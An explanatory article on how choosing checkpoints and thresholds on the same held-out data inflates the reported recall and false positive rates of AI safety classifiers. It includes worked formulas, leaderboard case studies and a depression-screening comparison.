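# Selection bias when safety classifiers are tuned and reported on the same held-out data

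## How a safety classifier is built, tuned and scored

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, filter or monitor, is a model that scores a prompt, a response or an action for harm and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Companies that deploy large language models use them to block harmful requests, hold back harmful answers or alert a human reviewer. Some are language models with billions of parameters. Others are tiny, such as the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which take the internal activations of Google's Gemini as input and score each prompt for cyberattack misuse.

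Anyone who deploys a classifier needs to know what share of harmful items it will flag and how many harmless ones it will flag by mistake. The usual evidence is a score on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that the developer kept out of training. Developers usually build many versions, keep the one that scores best on the held-out data, and sometimes publish that same score. On average, this score is higher than the one the chosen version would get on new data from the same source. The expected difference is called selection bias. It can arise without any cheating, and readers can't detect it from the published score alone.

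### From labelled data to a published score

Building a safety classifier starts with labels, which already involve judgement. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 prompts, most of which had an automatic toxicity score between 0 and 1. When every prompt scoring above 0.5 was counted as harmful, Alibaba's Qwen Guard flagged 84% of the harmful prompts. For the same model outputs, the figure is 71% with a labelling cut-off of 0.3 and 92% with a cut-off of 0.7.

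The developer then divides the labelled data into three sets. The developer fits the model's parameters on the training set and chooses between versions and settings on the validation set, which many papers call the development set. The test set is used only to estimate the performance of whatever the developer chose. No item should appear in more than one set, a rule that Kramár and colleagues followed for their probes.

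Training changes the parameters in small steps, and the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. The last checkpoint is not always the best, since a model trained for too long can start to memorise its examples. *Fence* (2026), a set of small guardrails for language-model applications, was trained for three passes through the data and validated every 10 steps. At that rate, a run of 600 steps gives 60 points at which the developer could stop and keep the model. Trying different random seeds, prompts and architectures multiplies that number. A candidate is any version or setting that could be chosen, whether a checkpoint, a seed, a prompt, a threshold or some combination.

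Developers then choose a checkpoint, usually by validation score. Some systems do this routinely. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guardrail that retrains in rounds. A new checkpoint goes live only if its F1, a score that combines catches and false alarms, is high enough on the newest attack scenario and does not fall too far on the older ones.

The checkpoint outputs a number for each item, so the developer has to pick the threshold above which the classifier flags. Many use 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B had their best F1 at thresholds around 0.1, so tuning the threshold can improve F1. Tuning also means that the developer uses data to choose the threshold as well as the checkpoint. The developer then computes the performance figures and publishes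 them.

### The counts behind the metrics

Suppose a developer has saved 20 checkpoints of a prompt classifier and holds out 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Suppose also that every checkpoint has a true recall of 90%: given an endless supply of new harmful prompts from the same source, each would flag nine in ten. No checkpoint is better than any other, but the developer has no way of knowing that. One checkpoint, at one threshold, might produce these counts:

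| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 180 of 200, or 90%.
- The miss rate is the rest of the harmful items, 10%. Some papers call it the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
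- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 180 of 230, or 78%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.84.

Precision depends on how common harmful prompts are in the data, while recall and the false positive rate do not. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the same classifier would raise 900 correct flags and 49,950 false ones per million prompts. Its precision would fall below 2%, and its F1 would fall too. An F1 from a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to how a filter would perform on ordinary traffic.

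Computing AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires the raw scores, not just the table. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

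AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how the classifier performs at the threshold in use. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for a guardrail built on BERT, a small language model. At a threshold of 0.48, the guardrail flags 86% of harmful items and about 6% of harmless ones (the latter calculated from the published precision and accuracy). At 0.13, it flags all of the harmful items and about 59% of the harmless ones.

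Harsh and colleagues rank their 14 models by recall because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm. Recall is a reasonable measure and exposes some very weak filters, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, which missed 75% of the harmful prompts in their benchmark, but it doesn't measure false alarms. Qwen Guard, which ranked first, also flagged about 46% of the harmless prompts, based on the paper's counts. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall, so recall should be reported with the false positive rate at the same threshold.

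### Why choosing a candidate spoils its score

When a single checkpoint is picked before anyone has looked at the held-out prompts, each of the 200 harmful prompts is like a toss of a weighted coin that comes up "flagged" 90% of the time. The count may be 176 or 185, but over many imaginary held-out sets it averages 180. The score is unbiased because the predictor is independent of the held-out data, a condition that Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*.

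The developer now scores all 20 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score. The checkpoints are equally good, so any difference between their scores is due to chance. One might flag 187 of the 200 prompts and another 174. The developer would then publish the first one's recall of 93.5%, but its recall on new prompts would fall back to about 90%. Each of the 20 scores is unbiased on its own, but the highest is biased upward because picking it favors checkpoints that were lucky on these particular prompts. In the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes a single shot, where one of them will probably hit the bullseye if enough poor archers try.

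The argument holds even when some candidates are truly better than others. The winner's held-out score is at least as high as the held-out score of the truly best candidate. On average, the best candidate's held-out score equals its true performance, and the winner's true performance can be no higher than that. So on average the winner's held-out score is at least as high as its own true performance. The size of the gap depends on how many candidates there are, how similar they are and how much held-out data there is. In the running example, it is a few percentage points at most.

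Picking the highest-scoring candidate is still sensible, because it is usually the best guess available. The only problem is reporting the score used to choose it as an estimate of its performance. The standard remedy is to run the chosen candidate once on a test set that was not used in the choice, so that the estimate is independent of the selection.

Using a test set to choose between candidates biases the winner's score on it, even if the file is labelled "test". In Seldin's example, a developer tunes one kind of model on validation data, dislikes its test result, tunes a neural network instead, and adopts the network because its test result is better. Tuning a threshold on the test set causes the same problem, and *GuardNet* (2026), which presents a detector for prompt attacks, warns against doing so on the final test set. The bias is sometimes small. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard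 Your LLM?* (2025) first chose checkpoints on test data, then repeated the choice on validation data, and the largest gap was 0.019 F1.

Dwork and colleagues note that a developer who fixes the list of candidates in advance can correct for how many there are fairly easily. Correcting is harder when someone looks at the scores, designs new candidates in response and scores those on the same data. The bias that builds up this way is called adaptive overfitting.

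### Contamination, distribution shift and sampling error

Other things can make a score misleading, and they call for different cures.

Sampling error is the difference between a score on a sample and the true rate. With 200 harmful prompts and a true recall of 90%, about two in three scores will fall between 88% and 92%, even when the checkpoint was fixed beforehand. Sampling error can raise or lower a score, and selection bias comes from picking the scores it raised. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, draws a related distinction. The trade site Executive Gov summarises it as the difference between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across a broader population of similar questions.

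Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies, in the training data. It can inflate a classifier's score even when that classifier was the only candidate. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual translation benchmark, describes how this usually happens: test items appear on the web and later models train on them, which nobody can undo afterwards. NIST (2026) sequesters the test data in its new evaluation programme for this reason.

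Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data the developer tested on and the kind the classifier receives in use. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) observe in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that safety classifiers get worse as the traffic they screen changes. A fresh test set from the original source removes selection bias but not distribution shift.

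### A clean protocol: the multi-turn safety probe

In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) built MTAG-Probe, a classifier for conversations in which a harmful aim emerges only over several turns. It flags unsafe conversations and marks the user's turns and words that count as evidence. They split 2,434 labelled conversations into 1,706 for training, 364 for development and 364 for testing, with half of each part unsafe. Many conversations come in pairs, one harmful and one benign version of the same scenario. They kept each pair and any related scenarios in the same part so that no test scenario appeared in the training data.

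The team made every choice using the development set. They compared six architectures, training each for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They chose the epoch to keep by how well the model located evidence, not by detection F1. For the winning architecture, this was epoch 8. They then set the detection threshold on a subset of the development data, made up of conversations whose user turns other AI models had written in advance. They chose the threshold that gave the highest recall with a false positive rate of at most 5%, which was 0.6451. They fixed this threshold before evaluating on the test set and did not change it afterwards.

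On the test set, the probe flagged 143 of 182 unsafe conversations, a recall of 78.6%, and 10 of 182 benign ones, a false positive rate of 5.5%. Precision was 93.5%, F1 85.4% and AUROC 0.94. The labels are noisy, though. Two human annotators both judged the outcome unsafe or partly unsafe in only 117 of the 182 conversations labelled unsafe.

On test conversations of the same type as those used to set the threshold, the false positive rate was 8.6% (9 of 105), well over the 5% limit. Selection bias tends to cause this kind of overshoot, but chance could also explain it, since a classifier with a true rate of exactly 5% would flag nine or more of 105 about one time in twelve. Whatever the cause, reporting only the development figure would have hidden the 8.6% from readers.

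Subramanian and colleagues also keep figures from the two stages separate. Their flip rate is the share of unsafe conversations whose verdict changes to safe after deletion of the words that the probe ranks as the strongest evidence. With 15% of the user's words deleted, it was 41.2% on the development set and 48.4% on the test set. The development figure used an earlier, lower threshold of 0.445, and a higher threshold makes it easier for a verdict to flip, so the paper reports the two as distinct results rather than as an improvement on new data.

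The team later ran four altered versions of the model on the same test set to see what each component contributed. All four had higher average precision for detection than the full model (95.0% to 97.5%, against 94.5%). The team still kept the full model, which they had chosen on development data, because they mainly wanted to locate evidence. A team that wanted the best detection score might have switched, which would have turned the test set into a validation set.

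None of this guards against distribution shift. The probe detected 16.8% of the jailbreaks in MHJ, a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks by human attackers, although it had to judge each conversation without the assistant's final reply.

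## Choosing the best checkpoint: why the winner's score is too high

We can work out the size of the bias by hand in the running example, where 20 checkpoints each have a true recall of 90% and are tested on 200 harmful prompts.

### The best of 20 equal checkpoints

For a true recall p and n harmful prompts, the typical size of a score's sampling error, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/200) ≈ 0.021

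or 2.1 percentage points. That is about four prompts.

Among equally good checkpoints, the winner is the one with the largest error, and the largest of 20 errors is almost always positive. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal curve, the chance that all 20 fall below zero is about one in a million.

The same reasoning gives the average size of the largest error. All k errors lie below x standard errors with probability Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw from a standard normal distribution lies below x. The largest of k draws therefore averages

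κ(k) = k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx

standard errors, where φ is the height of the normal curve at x. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula, which also covers the second largest draw, the third largest and so on. For 20 draws the integral comes to 1.87. The winner's recall therefore averages 90% plus 1.87 × 2.1 points, or about 94%.

Many papers use √(2 ln k) instead of the integral. It shows how slowly the bias grows with the number of candidates but is too high when k is small. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the correct value is 1.03. For 20 candidates it gives 2.45, which would put the winner at 95.2%.

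The bias looks worse when expressed as a miss rate. A reported recall of 94% implies that the filter misses 6% of harmful prompts, but it actually misses 10%. Out of 10,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 get through instead of the expected 600, so the reported score leaves out two in every five misses. The same error in recall leaves out a larger share of the misses when the filter is better.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest false positive rate also biases the result, making the reported rate too low. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a true rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.7 points, and a developer who keeps the lowest of 20 independent rates will report about 3.7%. If the developer instead chooses by recall, at thresholds fixed beforehand, the chosen checkpoint's false positive rate is still an unbiased estimate, because chance errors on the harmful prompts are independent of those on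 the harmless ones. F1 depends on both kinds of prompt, so choosing by F1 tends to make both recall and the false positive rate look better than they are.

An ordinary error bar doesn't account for choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score contains the true recall about 95% of the time for a checkpoint picked in advance, but only about 60% of the time for the best of 20 independent checkpoints. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (Perry, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this failure and compares intervals that correct for it.

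### Checkpoints that make the same mistakes

The 94% figure depends on errors being independent, which is unrealistic for checkpoints from one training run. They are tested on the same 200 prompts and miss many of the same ones. If the held-out set happens to contain several unusually obscure requests, all 20 scores drop.

Suppose that the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of ρ. Each error then has a part common to all the checkpoints, with a fraction ρ of the variance, and a part of its own with the other 1 − ρ. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, split scores in this way. The common part moves every score by the same amount, so it can't affect which checkpoint wins, and it averages zero. Choosing the winner inflates only the checkpoint's own part, so

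bias = κ(k) × √(1 − ρ) × standard error.

At ρ = 0.8, the square root is 0.45 and the bias falls from 4.0 points to 1.8. The winner's recall then averages 91.8%, which implies a miss rate of 8.2%, nearly a fifth below the true rate of 10%.

| Candidates | κ(k) | √(2 ln k) | Winner's recall, independent errors | Winner's recall, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 92.2% | 91.0% |
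| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 93.3% | 91.5% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 94.8% | 92.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 95.3% | 92.4% |

Most of the bias comes from the first few candidates. Going from 20 to 100 candidates adds 1.4 points if the errors are independent and 0.6 if they correlate at 0.8. Halving the bias takes four times as many harmful prompts in the held-out set. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives designers of public leaderboards the same rule.

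An effective number of tries is another way to express the effect of correlation. Twenty checkpoints with ρ = 0.8 inflate the winner's score about as much as three independent ones would. At ρ = 1 the checkpoints all score the same, so a thousand of them would count as one.

A developer can estimate the bias by counting disagreements between checkpoints, without working out ρ. If two equally good checkpoints typically give different verdicts on a share d of the harmful prompts, the bias is κ(k) × √(d/(2n)). Hu and Tang use much the same method to estimate the noise between candidates from item-by-item results. In the running example, ρ = 0.8 means that two checkpoints disagree on about 7 of the 200 harmful prompts, compared with 36 if they were independent.

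A correlation of 0.8 may not be typical. Yang and Chen trained families of related language models and measured how strongly their sampling errors correlated on an average of two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of maths. In families whose members differed in features such as training data, training length and random seed, the median correlation was between 0.42 and 0.58. It was 0.81 in a family trained by direct preference optimization, which had changed the models only slightly. These models are not safety classifiers, so the figures are a loose guide at best. But at ρ = 0.5 the winner in the running example would average 92.8%, and a team that compares different data mixtures is probably closer to that than to the 91.8% at ρ = 0.8. Neighbouring checkpoints from a single run may well correlate at more than 0.8.

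### When some checkpoints really are better

Real candidates differ in quality, which makes choosing worthwhile and also reduces the bias. Hu and Tang give a formula for this case. Let the candidates' true recalls vary with a standard deviation of s, and let e be the standard deviation of each candidate's own sampling error. The winner's score then exceeds the candidates' average by κ(k) × √(s² + e²). A fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck, so

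bias = κ(k) × e²/√(s² + e²).

With ρ = 0.8, e is 0.95 points. If the 20 true recalls have a standard deviation of 1 point around 90%, the winner's measured recall averages 92.6% and its true recall averages 91.4%, a bias of 1.2 points. If the standard deviation is 2 points, these averages are 94.1% and 93.4%, and the bias is below 0.8 points. The bias is largest when all the candidates are equally good, in which case choosing between them gains nothing.

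Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. Some of the paper's simulated figures were wrong. Smith and Winkler published corrected figures in 2007 and confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart.

Hu and Tang tested their formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time. They scored every rewrite on 600 items, picked the best one using a small part of those items, and checked it on the rest. The formula predicts what fraction of the winner's measured lead is real. Over nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, its predictions were off by 0.064 on average. With 16 items, the real fraction ranged from 1% to 51%, depending on the setting. The formula overestimated this fraction where a few rewrites were extremely bad.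 Such candidates widen the spread but have little chance of being picked, so a developer who estimates s should probably leave out very poor early checkpoints.

Public leaderboards show the same pattern with models built by different teams. Xu and colleagues estimated how much the top score was inflated on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly resampling the tasks and re-ranking the models. The inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. The two largest estimates came from the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The researchers also checked the inflation directly by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winner's two scores differed by 2.4 points on average. The difference would be smaller on a full benchmark, because halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about 1.4.

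Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom, two of the 14 benchmarks, both test customer-service agents, and each has 114 tasks and 7 models. The estimated inflation was 2.2 points in Retail, where five models were too close to separate, and 0.2 points in Telecom, where one model was clearly ahead. The Telecom leader also scored 98%, where sampling error is smaller, but that probably explains only part of the difference in inflation.

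SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, had 173 entries. If they had all been equally good with independent errors, the formula would give an inflation of nearly 5 points. Xu and colleagues estimate 0.9 points, because most entries had no real chance of the top score and entries tend to fail on the same tasks. Even 0.9 points is large for this leaderboard, since seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller.

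### Scores near 100%

The normal curve is symmetric and has no upper limit, whereas recall cannot exceed 100%. The resulting error is small at a true recall of 90%. An exact binomial calculation gives 93.8% for the best of 20 independent checkpoints, and the normal approximation gives 94.0%.

The approximation breaks down at a true recall of 99%, where the standard error is 0.7 points and the formula gives a winning score of 100.3%, which is impossible. A single checkpoint with that recall has a 13% chance of flagging all 200 harmful prompts, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent checkpoints does so is 94%. If the true recall is 98%, the chance that at least one of the 20 flags them all is still 30%. So a developer with enough candidates can easily report a perfect score for a filter that misses one or two harmful prompts in a hundred.

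The usual standard error doesn't work here because it comes out as zero when a score of 100% is used for p, as if there were no uncertainty. Developers of very accurate filters should use the binomial distribution directly.

### Tries that readers cannot see

A developer who knows there were 20 checkpoints can do these calculations, but readers usually can't, because they see one score and don't know how many others the developer discarded.

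The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rate each model. From January to March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected 5,864 match-ups and asked each model who had made it. They identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider then made one model public, which took second place. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

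Singh and colleagues simulated how much a provider gains by testing many variants and publishing the best. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 rating points for ten variants, but the main text and the appendix give about 50 points for 20 variants that truly differ in quality. For 50 identical variants, the appendix gives 17.7 points.

LMArena, the organisation behind the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread of the simulated variants was arbitrary, and put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes up variants that really are better with variants that are lucky.

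The formulas above resolve much of this dispute. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues multiplied that by √(2 ln 50), or 2.80, to get 17.7. The exact multiplier is 2.25, which gives 14 points, fairly close to LMArena's 11. Their appendix also considers variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. By Hu and Tang's formula, the best of 50 such variants would score about 47 points above the average variant, with about 43 of those points real and 4 due to selection bias. Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as selection bias and conclude that it never vanishes, no matter how many votes are collected. The part that persists is a true difference in quality, at least as the site's visitors judge it.

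They can still fairly complain that the ranking partly reflects how many tries each provider had. A provider with 27 tries can publish the best of 27 models, while a provider with one try has to publish the only model it has.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model to the site twice, under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. As LMArena pointed out, the difference is within the error bars of about 20 points either side. But a provider that could keep the higher rating and withdraw the lower one would benefit from this noise.

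Unlike most held-out sets, Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the luck in the winner's score gradually averages out. LMArena also planned to label a score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer with a fixed set of 200 harmful prompts has no new data to correct the winning checkpoint's score.

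### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

Outsiders learned of Meta's 27 variants only because someone scraped the site. Usually nobody outside the company knows how many variants were tested, so readers can't calculate a correction. They can, however, answer the question Yang and Chen ask, which is how many hidden tries it would take before a published lead stopped being convincing.

They start from the lead of a published model over one fixed rival, divided by the lead's standard error. Call the result z. A reader who ignores selection would accept the lead as real, at the usual 5% level, if z exceeds 1.64. Now suppose that the provider privately scored k sibling models and published the best, and that none of the siblings is truly better than the rival. A lucky lead is most likely if every sibling is exactly as good as the rival, so Yang and Chen assume that. The probability that the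 best sibling leads by z or more is then

1 − E[Φ((z − √r × H)/√(1 − r))^k]

where H is a standard normal variable that represents the siblings' common luck, E is the average over H, and r is the correlation between the siblings' leads. Given H, the siblings' remaining errors are independent, which is why the power of k appears. The leads correlate even if the scores don't, since each sibling's lead subtracts the same rival's score.

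The sensitivity curve reverses this calculation. For each assumed correlation between the siblings' scores, it gives the largest k that keeps the probability at or below 5%. In one of Yang and Chen's examples, that k is 17 at a correlation of 0.56. The lead would then stand if there were up to 17 hidden variants and every pair correlated at 0.56 or more. It would not stand if there were 27. The curve does not estimate how many variants the provider really tried.

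The assumed correlation has to be the lowest correlation between any two variants, because an average would hide one unusual variant among near-copies, and that variant adds another chance of a high score by luck. Yang and Chen also calculate an effective number of tries, based on the lead needed for significance rather than the average inflation. By that measure, 27 correlated variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on the assumed correlation.

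That correlation is easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen compared five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on two benchmarks: MMLU, with 14,042 general-knowledge questions, and GSM8K, with 1,319 maths problems. Across all the questions, the typical correlation between two versions was 0.90. But the score was the plain average of the two benchmark results. GSM8K accounts for 91% of the variance of that average because it has far fewer questions, which makes its result noisier. The versions also agreed much less on maths, so the correlation of the score itself was 0.46. Since the bias is proportional to √(1 − ρ), someone who used 0.90 would underestimate it by more than half.

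The same mistake is possible with safety classifiers, because recall depends only on harmful prompts. In the running example, two checkpoints could disagree on 36 of the 200 harmful prompts and on none of the 1,000 harmless ones. They would agree on 97% of the held-out set, yet their errors in recall would be independent. If a developer averages recall over several categories of harm with equal weights, the smallest category will often contribute most of the noise.

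The correlation also depends on what would change in a fresh sample. When Yang and Chen redrew whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, it rose from 0.46 to 0.92. The same issue arises with a set of jailbreaks built from a handful of templates, because a fresh sample might contain new wordings of the old templates or new templates.

Yang and Chen then applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. They examined 394 claims that one model is better than the one ranked just below it. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even without correction for selection, and the median z was only 0.17. Sampling error alone is enough to explain those leads, whether or not there were hidden tries.

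The top model was one of the three exceptions, with a z of 2.61. With 27 hidden tries, its lead would hold only if every pair of siblings correlated at 0.69 or more. Allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs raises that threshold to 0.85, which is higher than the lowest pairwise correlation in any of the comparable families that Yang and Chen measured. On a newer version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model had a z of 3.01, and its lead survived every correction at 27 tries and a correlation of 0.56.

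All of this assumes a fixed family of candidates. The provider may choose among them however it likes, but the guarantee doesn't cover candidates it designs after seeing benchmark scores. Yang and Chen had no access to the providers' private records, so they could not confirm that any of the models they audited came from a fixed family.

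## Choosing the threshold on the data that is reported

Each possible threshold is also a candidate. Once a classifier has scored the held-out prompts, the developer can quickly compute the results at every threshold. Some developers keep the threshold with the highest F1 or a similar combined score. Others set a limit on false positives, say 1%, and keep the lowest threshold that stays within it.

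Maximising F1 and tuning to a limit on the false positive rate are both sensible ways to choose a threshold, but they distort the published figures when those figures come from the same prompts. Maximising F1 makes both recall and the false positive rate look better than they are, as it does when used to choose a checkpoint. If a developer tunes to a limit, the published false positive rate will be the one they aimed for, but the true rate may be well above or below it.

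### Maximising F1 or a similar score

The running example has 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, so up to 1,201 thresholds give different results. Picking the best of these inflates the score less than picking the best of 1,201 independent candidates, which would inflate it badly. Moving the threshold past one prompt changes only one verdict, so neighbouring thresholds make nearly the same errors, and thresholds far from the best one perform too poorly to score highest by chance.

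To estimate the bias, suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two normal distributions of equal width, far enough apart that one threshold gives a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose also that the developer picks the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is recall minus the false positive rate and is easier to analyse than F1. A large-sample approximation gives a bias of about 1.6 points in the index, with recall overstated by 1.3 points and the false positive rate understated by 0.3. Most of the bias is in recall because there are only a fifth as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, so each harmful prompt changes recall more than each harmless prompt changes the false positive rate.

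That is slightly less than the bias from choosing the best of three equally good, independent checkpoints. It also shrinks faster as the held-out set grows, because more data reduces the errors and narrows the range of thresholds close enough to the best one to be chosen by luck. The bias is therefore proportional to n^(−2/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for a fixed group of equally good checkpoints. Ten times as much data divides the bias by 4.6 instead of 3.2.

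### Evidence from depression screening

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues measured this bias on real data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024). The PHQ-9 has nine questions, and a patient whose total score reaches the cutoff screens positive for depression. The team pooled 100 earlier studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. The cutoff with the highest Youden index in the pool was 8. At that cutoff, sensitivity (recall) was 80.4% and specificity (the share of people without depression who screen negative) was 82.0%.

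The team then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and found the best cutoff in each sample. They compared its apparent accuracy with the true accuracy of a cutoff of 8. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Participants per sample | Sensitivity, sample's best cutoff | Specificity, sample's best cutoff | Sum of the two | Sensitivity, preset cutoff of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
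| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +7.0 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +4.6 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 | −0.1 |

The same procedure gave almost no error with a preset cutoff, so the choice of cutoff must cause the rest. The errors in sensitivity and specificity add up to the error in the Youden index, which is a lower bound on the selection bias because no cutoff has a higher true index than a cutoff of 8. The 6.4-point error in sensitivity is harder to interpret, because when a sample leads to a cutoff below 8, some of the gain in sensitivity is real and comes with lower specificity.

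Given 7.0 points at 100 participants, the n^(−2/3) rule predicts 4.4, 2.4 and 1.5 points for the larger samples, close to what the team found. The rule is only approximate here because PHQ-9 totals are whole numbers.

The largest errors occur in samples with very few cases, such as a sample of 100 in which only about 10 people have depression. A held-out set with 200 harmful prompts has about as many positive cases as a sample of 2,000, for which the bias in recall would probably be below 1.8 points. Small samples are still realistic for medicine. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 such studies, in which the median study had 194 participants and about 20 cases.

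The cutoffs varied widely across samples from the same population, from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000. In the review, 76% of studies found a best cutoff that differed from the standard one, and researchers in 40% of those studies recommended their own cutoff for their own population. Levis and colleagues think many of these differences are due to chance. A safety team that tunes a separate threshold for each language or category of harm, with a few dozen harmful examples in each, could easily make the same mistake.

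### Should developers just use 0.5?

A developer could avoid this bias by leaving the threshold at 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* argues that this common practice "may significantly understate model performance", because ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard reached their best F1 at thresholds near 0.1. In the same tests, Gemma-3-it 27B, a general language model prompted to act as a filter, gave similar results at every threshold and flagged too much at all of them.

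The definition of F1 helps explain why 0.5 is a poor default. F1 equals twice the number of harmful prompts caught, divided by the number flagged plus the number harmful. Flagging one more prompt with probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if p is more than half the current F1. If a classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, its best threshold would therefore be half of its best F1, and so at most 0.5. A peak at 0.1 would then mean an F1 of only 0.2. ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard have far higher F1 than that, so their scores must be too low as probabilities of harm, at least on this benchmark.

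The benchmark's team is right that 0.5 has no special status. That is a reason to tune the threshold, but the developer can do so on separate data. The team ran its sweep on the benchmark itself, so the F1 at the peak is slightly too high. The bias is probably tiny because the benchmark has 13,830 prompts, and chance could hardly have moved the peak from 0.5 to 0.1. The bias would matter more if someone chose a separate threshold for each language, since the set of local-culture prompts written by native speakers has only 420 to 480 per language.

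A developer who wants a fair F1 on this benchmark can choose the threshold on other prompts of the same kind, then score the benchmark once. If there are no such prompts, the developer can choose it on one half of the benchmark and score the other half. The benchmark's headline metric, the area under the precision–recall curve, avoids the problem because it covers all thresholds.

### Just meeting a false positive limit

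A developer who wants a false positive rate of 1% can sort the 1,000 harmless prompts by score and set the threshold at the 11th highest score. If the classifier flags only prompts that score above the threshold, it flags 10 of them, and the developer reports a rate of 1.0%. This method would give 1.0% with any classifier, good or bad, so the reported rate isn't a measurement of this one.

To work out what the true rate is likely to be, we define u for each harmless prompt as the share of all harmless prompts from the same source that would score higher. A prompt with u = 0.01 is at the edge of the top 1%. Since 1% of harmless prompts are in the top 1%, 2% are in the top 2%, and so on, the u of a randomly drawn harmless prompt is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This is true of any classifier, provided that no two prompts have the same score.

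Suppose that the developer draws m harmless prompts and puts the threshold at the r-th highest score, so that r − 1 of them are flagged. The true false positive rate is the u of the prompt at the threshold. This is the r-th smallest of m random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta distribution:

true false positive rate ~ Beta(r, m − r + 1), with mean r/(m + 1).

The r-th smallest number exceeds x only if at most r − 1 of the m numbers fall below x. The chance that the true rate exceeds x is therefore the chance that a binomial count with m trials and success probability x is at most r − 1.

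In the running example, r is 11 and m is 1,000. The true rate averages 11/1,001, or 1.1%, and lies between 0.55% and 1.8% with 95% probability. The selection bias is thus only a tenth of a percentage point, and the spread matters much more. On a million harmless prompts, the developer would expect 10,000 false alarms and might get anything from 5,500 to 18,000. The true rate has a 58% chance of exceeding the 1% limit.

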